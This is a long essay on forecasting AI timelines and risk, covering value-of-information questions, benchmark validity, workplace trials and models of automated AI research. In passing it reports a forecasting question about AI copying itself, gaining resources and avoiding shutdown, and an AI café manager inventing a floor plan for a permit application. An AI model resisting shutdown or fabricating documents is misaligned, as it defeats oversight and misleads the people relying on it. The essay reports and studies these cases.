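| Question | Resolves | Concerned | Sceptics | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 2030 | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
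| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2030 | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| AI creates and deploys new AI software on its own | 2030 | 0.40% | 0.03% | 1.58% |
| The compute needed for top performance falls 100-fold in a month | 2030 | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.43% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 2030 | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 2030 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
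| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2030 | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |
| World output grows more than 15% in a year | 2070 | 8.93% | 0.02% | −5.34% |

Among the questions due by 2030, the one about copying and shutdown would reduce disagreement most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting its quick and detailed versions together. In the median pair, the sceptic put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and the concerned person put it at 22.9%. A yes would widen the gap from 22.7 points to 30.3, because the concerned person would become much more worried and the sceptic hardly more. A no would narrow it to 19.2. Weighting the two outcomes gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point smaller than the original. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points because they apply the 5.35% reduction from the logarithmic measure to the original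 gap.

The question about explosive growth was by far the most informative for the concerned group, but it was almost uninformative for the sceptics and widened the gap for the median pair. The question about alignment researchers divided people even more, because the sceptics didn't treat those researchers as authorities. The more likely answer, no, would raise one person's forecast from 30% to 33.8% and leave the other's near zero.

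With such small groups, some of these rankings could be due to chance. When Rosenberg and colleagues resampled the participants, the concerned group's highest-ranked questions mostly kept their places, but much of the sceptics' ranking was noise. Medians also hide questions that would tell particular people more. If each person could pick their own best question, the typical concerned participant would remove about 5% of their uncertainty and the typical sceptic nearly 10%.

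Forecasters can also look for questions whose answers would surprise the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated the sceptics' VOI using the concerned group's probabilities that each event would happen. For the question about copying and shutdown, the median rose about 120-fold, because the concerned group thought a yes was far likelier. The concerned group therefore expected the sceptics to learn much more from the answer than the sceptics did. The event is a good subject for a bet because the two sides disagree so much about how likely it is.

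Interviewing experts seems to produce better questions than picking popular ones. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 24 experts and superforecasters which events would change their estimates of extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters, mostly sceptical of AI risk, then compared some of these with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

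Even the best questions removed little uncertainty. The best overall, about AI causing large-scale deaths and a government response that fails, removed 6.3% on average but resolves only in 2050. The best question resolving by 2030, about AI systems depriving large numbers of people of things such as bank accounts or voting rights, removed 3.6%. A question about revenue from deep learning removed 1.7%, six times as much as the best of the popular questions. That is encouraging for timeline forecasters, who already follow revenue, but eight people are too few to establish a ranking.

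Having an AI model choose the question doesn't yet look like a good alternative. Dai and colleagues had eight models propose events that might shift the odds on 293 prediction-market questions within 30 days, then measured how much the market price moved when each event was decided. Even the strongest models tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, did only slightly better than a baseline that picked moments at random. Markets often react before an expected event, so the method probably misses some good questions. Scores correlated strongly with the models' general ability, so newer models may well do better.

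All these studies of human forecasters concern extinction by 2100, and the events of the next few years can resolve only some of the uncertainty about the rest of the century. The sceptics also started so low that they couldn't expect to move far without contradicting their own forecasts. A test should be able to change forecasts more in a dispute about timelines. Someone at 0.1% can assign at most a 10% chance to an answer that would raise their forecast to 1%, while B, at 20%, can assign up to a 25% chance to one that would raise B's forecast to 80%.

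The Forecasting Research Institute is pessimistic for a more general reason, arguing that if one question could do much to reduce a large disagreement, the people involved would already disagree less. I don't think this follows, because two forecasters can agree completely about what explosive growth would mean and still have to wait to find out whether it is coming. The argument is stronger for events that people can already investigate.

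### What a good question needs

A question is worth testing if it meets four conditions:

- The two sides expect different answers.
- The answer will arrive before AI does most AI research.
- Both sides accept the likelihoods before anyone knows the result.
- Developers can't easily train their models to produce the result.

Two sides that disagree about the main question will give a test result different probabilities if they agree on how likely it is under each answer and those likelihoods differ. A and B's forecasts for the trial differ by 24 points, which is the 60-point gap between their views multiplied by the 0.4 difference between the likelihoods. If two people who disagree strongly about the main question give a result almost the same probability, either the result is weak evidence or they disagree about what it means.

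A nearly saturated benchmark is usually a poor test because both sides expect the same result. The best score on FrontierMath had reached 94% by September 2026, so A and B would both expect a model to pass 95% before long. If they put the chance of this at 0.95 in a fast world and 0.90 in a slow one, success would raise B's probability of a fast world only from 20% to 21%. A failure would be more informative, but both consider it less than 10% likely. The risk study included a similar question on AI coding, which was uninformative for the median sceptic; the concerned group gave it 65% and the sceptics 70%.

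A test suite can also run out of hard tasks, as METR's did at about 16 hours. Suppose A and B ask whether models will reach a horizon of 100 hours by a certain date, and again agree on 0.6 and 0.2. If there is only an even chance that anyone will have tasks long enough to measure it, the probabilities of a recorded yes fall to 0.3 and 0.1. A yes would be as informative as before, but a no would move A only to 76% and B to 16%, because it might mean only that nobody could measure the horizon. A and B should agree to discard the question if the tasks don't exist by then.

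Timing is harder to fix, because the most informative events tend to happen close to the outcome. Whether growth would exceed 15% by 2070 mattered a great deal to the concerned group, but the answer could come decades after AI had automated its own research. Even a question that resolves at the end of 2028 comes too late for forecasters who expect that automation in 2027. Karger and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because people often dispute the importance of questions that resolve quickly and clearly. They suggest using several early indicators that are closely related to the long-term outcome but only weakly related to one another.

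The likelihoods also change if developers can train for the test. A company that practises on near-copies of the research projects might succeed in a slow world too. If that raises the probability of success in a slow world from 0.2 to 0.5, the likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.2 and a success moves B only to 23%. Keeping the projects secret helps, but companies can still practise on similar ones. It is safer to use questions whose answers don't exist yet, such as the results of experiments that nobody has run.

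An excuse that one side thinks of afterwards has the same effect on the likelihood ratio. Even the best question in the risk study had this problem. One sceptic, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, pointed out that AI might be only barely able to copy itself and avoid shutdown, that it might never do so outside a test, and that a yes would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some of the concerned group had a reason to worry less after a yes, because it would show that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

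These are reasonable points, but they would have sounded much less reasonable if people had first raised them after losing. A and B should each write down how they would explain away the result they don't expect, then revise the likelihoods with those explanations in mind. Some objections will be hard to foresee because people who disagree often think in different terms, as *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* points out. But if B's revised probability of success in a slow world is 0.5, they will have learned in an afternoon that the trial isn't worth running.

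## Testing whether benchmark gains carry over to ordinary work

AI agents could succeed in a trial of research projects and still be far from doing anyone's job, if the projects were tidier than the job. Test designers call this a problem of construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor say existing benchmarks have this problem. The *AI 2027* team thinks the gap is smaller and gives particular weight to RE-Bench and HCAST, two sets of research and software tasks from which METR drew many of its time-horizon tasks. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about those tasks, a date based on METR's curve could be badly wrong even if the curve continues as expected.

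A clean task comes with complete instructions, all the necessary materials and a clear way to tell whether the result is right. A messy task has unclear goals, depends on a lot of context or on other people, or produces a result that is hard to judge. Benchmarks consist mostly of clean tasks, while most jobs include many messy ones. Forecasters disagree about whether AI that improves at clean work also improves at messy work, and how long that takes.

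### Why checkable work improves first

Developers train models on clean tasks using reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and the training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to success. Checking code may take only seconds, but a shopkeeper may wait months to learn whether a change of stock was wise, and even then can't see what would have happened without it.

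Wiblin reports that METR and many others consider the amount of feedback the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest. AI companies also have commercial reasons to concentrate on code, because programmers are expensive and better coding models help the companies build their next models.

Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much this training improves performance on tasks that a program can't check. If it helps a lot, more training on code and mathematics might be enough to bring AI to human level at messy work. AI could instead become a superhuman programmer and remain mediocre at running a small business if the training helps only a little. Wiblin suspects that the companies have measured this privately, but he has found no published results.

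Lifland argues that long tasks share skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, which suggests that benchmark gains will carry over strongly to ordinary work. For the opposite view, Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how quickly developers could gather experience on real roads. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. Slow feedback matters much less to a learner that gets a lot out of each example, and the group expects AI to become such a learner. This answers the claim of a fixed speed limit, but it leaves open when AI will learn that efficiently.

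### Two trials with experienced developers

METR has twice tried to measure how AI affects real programming. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, which took about two hours each. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

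The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but AI increased it by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

This result fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the same generation of models already had impressive scores on coding benchmarks. Becker and colleagues interpreted it more cautiously. The developers they studied knew their large, mature projects extremely well and had to meet high standards, so AI might still have helped people in other settings. Later models might help even these developers.

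The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

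*AI 2027* could reasonably claim some support from the estimates, which moved in the direction it would predict within about a year. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the measured savings are still small for models with such high scores. Data with these problems don't give either reading much support. Both trials also measured people working with AI, rather than whether AI can do the work alone.

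### GDPval and its graders

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is OpenAI's broader test of office work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a deliverable such as a spreadsheet or a legal memo. On a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared a model's deliverable with a professional's without knowing which was which. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons.

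By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the human's work to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time, but the graders were now AI models. Wiblin expects that people would have been less generous to the model. He is still confident that the models improved a lot, because less than a year earlier, AI graders had preferred the human work.

Patwardhan and colleagues tested their own AI grader, which was based on GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader agreed less well with people when it judged OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human graders.

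The research company Artificial Analysis publishes the most current scores, using its own version of the test. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company replaced its single AI judge with three in June 2026 and set the human experts' level at about 1,000 points. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, the next version, uses one DeepSeek model, fixed at 1,600, as the reference point instead and gives Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 1,866. On the usual formula for such ratings, Opus 5.5 should beat the DeepSeek model in about 82% of comparisons. The score can't be converted into a win rate against people unless Artificial Analysis also places human work on the new scale.

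Even a very high win rate would save less time than it seems to, because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate the gain when an expert tries the model once and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough:

speed-up = H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

Here H is the time an expert needs for the task, M is the model's time, R is the time to review the result, and w is the model's win rate. H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times faster than a person and won 39% of the time, which gives a speed-up of only 1.12. A win rate of 95% would give a speed-up of about 3, and a win rate of 100% would give 3.6.

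Narayanan and Kapoor can discount the rising GDPval scores because the benchmark gives the model the whole context in one message and leaves out work that involves talking to people, unwritten knowledge or a company's own software. *AI 2027* can still draw some support from the scores. No program can check whether a slide deck is good, so progress across 44 occupations suggests that some skill carries over from tasks that programs can check. But companies can also train models on office tasks with AI graders, which weakens this evidence.

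### A shop and a café

Andon Labs has tried something much closer to a whole job. It put an AI manager called Luna, based on Claude, in charge of a shop in San Francisco, and another called Mona, based on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI managers hire staff, order stock and deal with suppliers and officials. People do the physical work, and Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs employs them directly and guarantees their pay.

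Both businesses more or less function. Mona arranged the café's electricity and broadband and managed two baristas, but sometimes missed the deadline for the day's food order. Mona also made up a floor plan for an outdoor seating application. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on Mona's order of 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Wiblin judges that Luna handles daily operations fairly well but gives hardly any thought to long-term strategy.

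| Business | Starting balance | Later balance | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, San Francisco | $94,000 | $64,000 | About three months |
| Café, Stockholm | $18,000 | $2,000 | Two months |

The losses are hard to interpret. Most of the shop's money went on rent. The café, which opened in mid-April, already had less than $5,000 left in May, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), but startup costs may account for much of its loss. Most new cafés run by people fail too. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, Andon Labs wrote that it runs the café to expose AI's failures and doesn't regard it as a commercial venture. To learn how far AI managers fall short, Andon Labs would need to compare them with human managers who have similar premises and the same starting money.

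Vending-Bench 2, a simulated business, comes closer to providing a trend. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. The best models in mid-2025 finished with about $1,000, and the best models a year later finished with about $10,000. The benchmark's creators estimate that a good human player could make more than $60,000. Some recent models earned less because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically.

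Wiblin says the difficulties of AI managers were the only evidence from early 2026 that made him expect AGI later. These difficulties should matter less to the two sides of this dispute, who had already agreed that AI might still fail at simple chores in 2029. The AI Futures Project also expects the most important early users of AI to be AI companies, governments and the military, so its forecast doesn't depend on how well AI runs cafés. A clear profit would be much more informative. Wiblin would take it as a sign that AI was close to doing entire jobs, and it would count against the view that clean benchmarks are a poor guide to messy work.

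### More code than software

Another possible test is whether AI leads to more finished software, not just more code. Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI increased the amount of code written or the number of changes submitted by 14% to 51%.

Some of that increase may not reflect a gain in productivity. Becker and colleagues warn that AI can lead developers to write longer code that does the same thing, or to split one change into several, which raises these counts.

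Even a real gain in coding may lead to few extra releases. Suppose writing code is half of the work behind a release and AI makes it three times as fast. The other half still takes as long as before, so the whole release takes two-thirds of the time, and developers can publish only 1.5 times as many.

Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, because they think many slow steps separate a capability from its effects. But the *AI 2027* authors signed a statement that makes much the same claim about AI research before strong AGI, that whenever AI automates one part, something else will hold up the process. Both sides would therefore expect releases to grow more slowly than code, so this result would hardly distinguish their views. They disagree about whether AI will soon take over the rest of the work, and a count of releases can't settle that in advance.

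### Matching clean and messy work

None of these studies shows whether AI's performance on messy tasks is catching up with its performance on clean ones. Wiblin considers this one of the handful of most important questions for forecasting AI's effects on society, and knows of no evaluation that can answer it. Messy and clean tasks usually differ so much that nobody can say what equal progress on both would mean. Researchers could avoid this problem by making a clean and a messy version of the same task.

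Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. They tested only one model, so the result measures the gap between performance with full and shortened instructions but can't show whether that gap is closing.

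A full test would start with perhaps 200 unpublished pieces of finished work from several occupations. Each would become a task with a clean version and a messy one. In the clean version, the request states the goal, supplies the right files and lists what the result must contain. The messy version starts with the same requirements, but the model has to find them. The request is vague, the facts are scattered among irrelevant files, a person playing a colleague answers questions if asked, and one requirement changes halfway through. Some tasks should have only one of these complications, so researchers can tell whether missing context causes more trouble than working with other people.

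Experts from a single pool would be randomly assigned one version of a task, and nobody would see the same task twice. Graders would compare each model's work with that of an expert who had the same version. People also do worse when instructions are vague, so comparing a model that lacked the full brief with an expert who had it would exaggerate the model's weakness.

The experts would have to work without AI, which METR's experience shows is now hard to arrange. METR suggests running shorter, more intense experiments with higher pay, or assigning fixed tasks so that participants can't withhold any, and either approach would suit a matched test.

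At least four generations of models should attempt every task, with the same tools and spending limit. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points just by telling it to check its work thoroughly, so each model should get a comparable amount of help from its instructions before anyone attributes a gap to a lack of ability.

### Measuring whether the gap narrows

The difference between the two win rates can be a misleading measure. In the table, the model's odds of winning are always 2.7 times as high on clean tasks as on messy ones.

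| Win rate, clean | Win rate, messy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 20 |
| 60% | 36% | 24 |
| 80% | 60% | 20 |
| 95% | 88% | 7 |

The gap in points shrinks sharply at the end only because the clean score can't go much higher. This could be mistaken for messy work catching up, but the gap doesn't change when measured in odds.

Forecasters can avoid choosing between these scales by measuring the delay between models reaching a given win rate against experts on clean tasks and reaching it on messy ones. Suppose models first win half the time on clean tasks in early 2025 and on messy tasks in early 2026, a delay of 12 months. If they reach 70% on clean tasks in mid-2025 and on messy tasks in mid-2026, the delay hasn't changed, but if they don't reach 70% on messy tasks until early 2027, it has grown to 18 months. Forecasters can add the delay directly to a date taken from METR's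 curve.

If *AI 2027* is right, scores on messy tasks should trail scores on clean ones by about a year or less, and that delay should stay steady or shrink. A delay that grew with each generation of models would count against it, and so would scores that stayed flat on messy tasks while rising on clean ones. Narayanan and Kapoor should predict a growing delay, with models still far below experts on messy tasks long after passing them on clean ones. Their complaint about construct validity would look much weaker, at least for work of this kind, if models matched experts on messy tasks within a year or so of matching them on clean ones. Each side should set its own numbers before anyone runs the models.

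Such a result should move both sides only moderately. Suppose forecaster A gives the fast view a probability of 80% and forecaster B gives it 20%. Both agree that a steady or shrinking delay has a 70% chance of appearing if that view is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong. Finding such a delay would raise A to 90% and B to 37%, while finding a growing delay would lower them to 63% and 10%.

Both sides could explain away an unfavorable result, and they should discuss how beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect slow effects even if AI's capabilities advance rapidly, so a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt their view. A matched test can't confirm or refute that claim. They accept that their claims about other barriers would face a much harder test if AI agents crossed the thresholds for large real-world effects, and they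 planned to build a system to detect when that happens.

The *AI 2027* forecasters could say that failures at messy office work don't matter, because AI companies can tidy up their own research tasks before giving them to AI. To prevent this objection, the two sides would have to agree beforehand which of the messy tasks require skills that AI research also needs.

A deeper objection is that the messy version is also a benchmark. A company could train its models on thousands of vague requests with scripted colleagues, and the delay would shrink without the models getting better at any real job. Adding new kinds of complication in each round would help. Researchers could also give the same models to real workplaces and check whether the models that score better on the messy version leave managers with less work to redo.

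### Grading and cost

The grading rule alone can create a gap between scores on clean and messy tasks. According to Wiblin, Claude Fable 5 met every requirement on only about 3% of tasks in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of long office projects. If a project had 20 requirements and a model had an independent 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them 3% of the time. At 95% it would succeed on 36% of projects, and at 98% on 67%. A researcher who scored messy tasks this way and clean ones by average quality would find a huge gap, then a sudden jump in the messy-task scores as models improved.

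AA-Briefcase's grading is also worth copying. Artificial Analysis uses yes-or-no checks for whether the model found requirements hidden across the files, and separate comparisons to judge the quality of the analysis and the presentation. A matched test should use the same checks for both versions, because otherwise a well-presented report that misses a hidden requirement might win.

With 200 pairs, the test could detect only a fairly large change. If results are independent, each win rate measured on n pairs has a variance of at most 1/(4n). A change in the gap between two generations involves four win rates, so its standard error is at most 1/√n, or about 7 points for 200 pairs, and the 95% interval extends about 14 points either way. Using the same tasks for every model and running each several times should narrow the interval, but a change of a few points would still be weak evidence.

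Most of the money would go to graders. At the wages Patwardhan and colleagues assumed, an expert costs $361 per task and a grader costs $86 per comparison. Hiring one expert for each of the 400 versions would cost about $144,000. If three people graded each of the four models on every version, the 4,800 comparisons would cost about $413,000 and take 8,700 hours. Messy tasks take longer and experienced professionals earn more than the median, so the total would probably be closer to a million dollars.

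The test could be much cheaper if AI judges graded everything and people graded only a random quarter, which would cut the cost of human grading to about $103,000. The researchers would have to compare AI and human grades separately for clean and messy work and for each generation of model. If AI judges overrated only the newest models' messy work, the delay would seem to shrink when it hadn't.

The researchers could get a first answer from existing models, which already span several generations. Companies withdraw old models from sale, but anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it. The tasks and the human work would take most of the time, and the first comparison across generations could be ready within months.

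## Testing whether automated research speeds up AI progress

AI that catches up with experts on messy work could also take over AI research. The second dispute about relevance is whether the curves would then hold, steepen or flatten, since people did most of the research behind the measurements so far.

### Four models of automation

At the CSET workshop, where each side could explain away contrary evidence, participants pictured automation in different ways. Toner and colleagues describe four models:

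- Explosion. AI makes research perhaps 20% more productive at first. Better models take over more of the work, and the gain grows to 10-fold, then 100-fold, then 1,000-fold. Some tasks resist automation for a while, but faster progress soon overcomes them.
- Fizzle. AI takes over more and more of the research, as in an explosion, but each round of research improves the models too little to keep the process going. Capabilities level off fairly early.
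- Amdahl's law. AI automates some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but people still have to devise research programmes or operate data centres. Those activities set the pace.
- Expanding pie. Whenever AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

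Toner and colleagues adapted their diagrams of Amdahl's law and the expanding pie from Sayash Kapoor, and both models fit the slow change that he and Narayanan expect. The *AI 2027* forecast depends on something closer to an explosion in AI progress. Full automation alone wouldn't show which view is right, because progress could still fizzle out at a company with no human researchers left.

### How much a bottleneck costs

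Engineers use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it. Applied to research, it gives

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

where p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster that share goes. If AI does 80% of the work 10 times faster, research as a whole goes 3.6 times faster. It can never go more than 5 times faster, because the other 20% takes as long as before.

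| Share AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

Two forecasters can agree that AI will soon do 80% of the research work and still expect very different speedups, because the remaining 20% limits how fast research can go. *AI 2027* accepts that bottlenecks will hold research back until strong AGI arrives, but disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether AI will then remove the last of them.

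Human review became the slowest step at Anthropic once Claude was generating so much code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI could presumably take over much of the reviewing too, but another step would then be the slowest.

The formula also assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas in the expanding-pie model the list grows. Suppose AI does 80% of the old work 10 times faster, but researchers now need to do new work that takes 10% as long as the whole project used to. The speed-up falls from 3.6 times to 2.6 times. The lower figure understates the benefit if the new work makes the research better, so a test should measure how much the AI models improve as well as how quickly projects finish.

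### When acceleration sustains itself

Amdahl's law gives the speed of research at a given level of automation. Whether that speed keeps rising depends on whether AI researchers get better faster than improvements get harder to find.

In the simplest case, a company's AI systems do all of its research on a fixed number of chips. Suppose that doubling the quality of the software doubles research effort, because the same chips can then do twice as much useful research. Progress accelerates only if each doubling of research effort more than doubles software quality.

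Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a standard economic model of innovation. With A for the efficiency of the software and R for research effort, it can take the form

improvement in A per year = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how much harder improvements get as A rises. The return to research is λ / β. If R grows in proportion to A, every doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^(λ − β). If β is 1, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last when λ is 1.2, and 15% more when λ is 0.8. A forecaster who bends METR's curve upwards is therefore making an assumption about λ and β, even if neither appears in the forecast.

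Real companies still employ people, and software that is twice as efficient need not double their research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply three quantities. Acceleration is "self-sustaining", meaning that it would continue without more researchers or chips, if

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of efficiency > 1

They estimate a return to research of about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of methods have both roughly tripled each year. They also estimate that capability, measured on the Epoch index, rises 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. With these estimates, the product exceeds 1 if each point on the index adds more than 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching models had made its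 research 15% more productive.

Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found any productivity gain for programmers. Anthropic staff later reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over the 16 points is 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even this estimate is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate the benefit. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that labour sped up by a factor of 1.55, which would be less than 3% a point.

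The gap between 9% and 15% is unreliable because the 15% threshold depends on uncertain growth rates. The threefold efficiency gain comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining alone. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. If that estimate is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9%. But effort may be growing faster too. If it grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%.

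The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, each of those points would have added 19%. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the figure has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

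Progress can also speed up without being self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a "reproduction number" like the one for an epidemic. It compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, and improvements compound from one development cycle to the next only if it exceeds 1. In the paper's simplest model, a company that becomes more productive for a reason other than this feedback makes faster progress without changing the number.

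METR's November estimate for Anthropic, 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, is therefore compatible with either an explosion or a single rise to a faster but steady pace. Telling them apart requires measurements over several generations of models.

### Compute and other limits

Automated researchers need chips both to run on and to do experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and similar work, and 10% to final training runs. If a company suddenly had ten times as many researchers, each would have a tenth as much compute for experiments. The supply of compute is still growing about threefold a year, which eases the shortage for now.

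How much limited compute would slow automated researchers depends on whether good judgement can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from how companies respond to changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their results were inconclusive. A company could test it directly by randomly varying how much labour and compute its teams get. Because this is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If managers expect little from doubling researchers alone but a great deal from doubling both, that would suggest compute is a serious limit.

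Some better methods also need large training runs to show their full benefit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison between transformers, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as LSTMs at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress is like this, an automated research team with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of improvements it could use.

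Cunningham and colleagues read the same evidence differently. Researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the present size. Past data can't settle this, because compute has never stopped growing for long enough to test it.

AI might also improve only some parts of the software. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double its speed, while improvements to how a model learns might have no such limit. If training has two steps and AI can improve only one, further gains hardly matter once that step takes almost no time. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting temporary speedup a growth spurt. Someone who saw only its first year could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

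They also distinguish narrow acceleration from broad acceleration. AI could become much better at optimising code and training methods, which would be enough to sustain the feedback loop, without improving any faster at work that requires scarce data or is hard to check. A forecaster could then correctly predict an explosion in AI research but be wrong about how quickly AI would improve at work in offices and hospitals.

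### What forecasters expected to change their minds

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot study of this dispute, with 8 experts in AI or AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. The participants estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. They also estimated how likely this would be if AI reached various milestones by 2027.

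That threshold is demanding. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so effective compute has grown roughly 12- to 15-fold a year. Fitting six years of that growth into two would require effective compute to grow about 1,700- to 3,400-fold a year. If physical compute kept growing at its old pace, algorithmic progress would have to be five to six times as fast as it was. Participants thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and expected improvements made after pretraining to be the most likely source of faster progress.

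| Forecast of a threefold acceleration | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| With no condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The gap falls from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and METR concludes that the result of month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement. But going by these medians, success would raise the superforecasters' odds about 2.5-fold, bringing them close to the experts', and would hardly change the experts' odds. Both groups would still think a threefold acceleration by 2029 much less likely than not.

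RE-Bench, METR's set of day-long research tasks, would barely matter to either group. Many participants already expected AI to beat people on it by 2027. An unnamed superforecaster or expert quoted by METR objected that it leaves out novelty and open-ended planning, which seemed important for speeding up research.

The groups also disagreed about what would follow if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. The expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. As in the risk study, some of the disagreement may be about whether to trust the judges.

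Agreement on research speed also did little to resolve the dispute about AI's effects on society. The study asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even with a tenfold acceleration. Most experts took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

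With 18 participants, a couple of people could noticeably shift these medians. METR says the experts were not representative of the field and that some participants seemed to interpret the definitions differently. The pilot is more useful for deciding which questions to study properly than for estimating the chance of an acceleration.

### What companies have measured so far

Anthropic publishes the most direct figures on how much research AI does. Its R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% was at AL3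 or higher, and none was at AL5.

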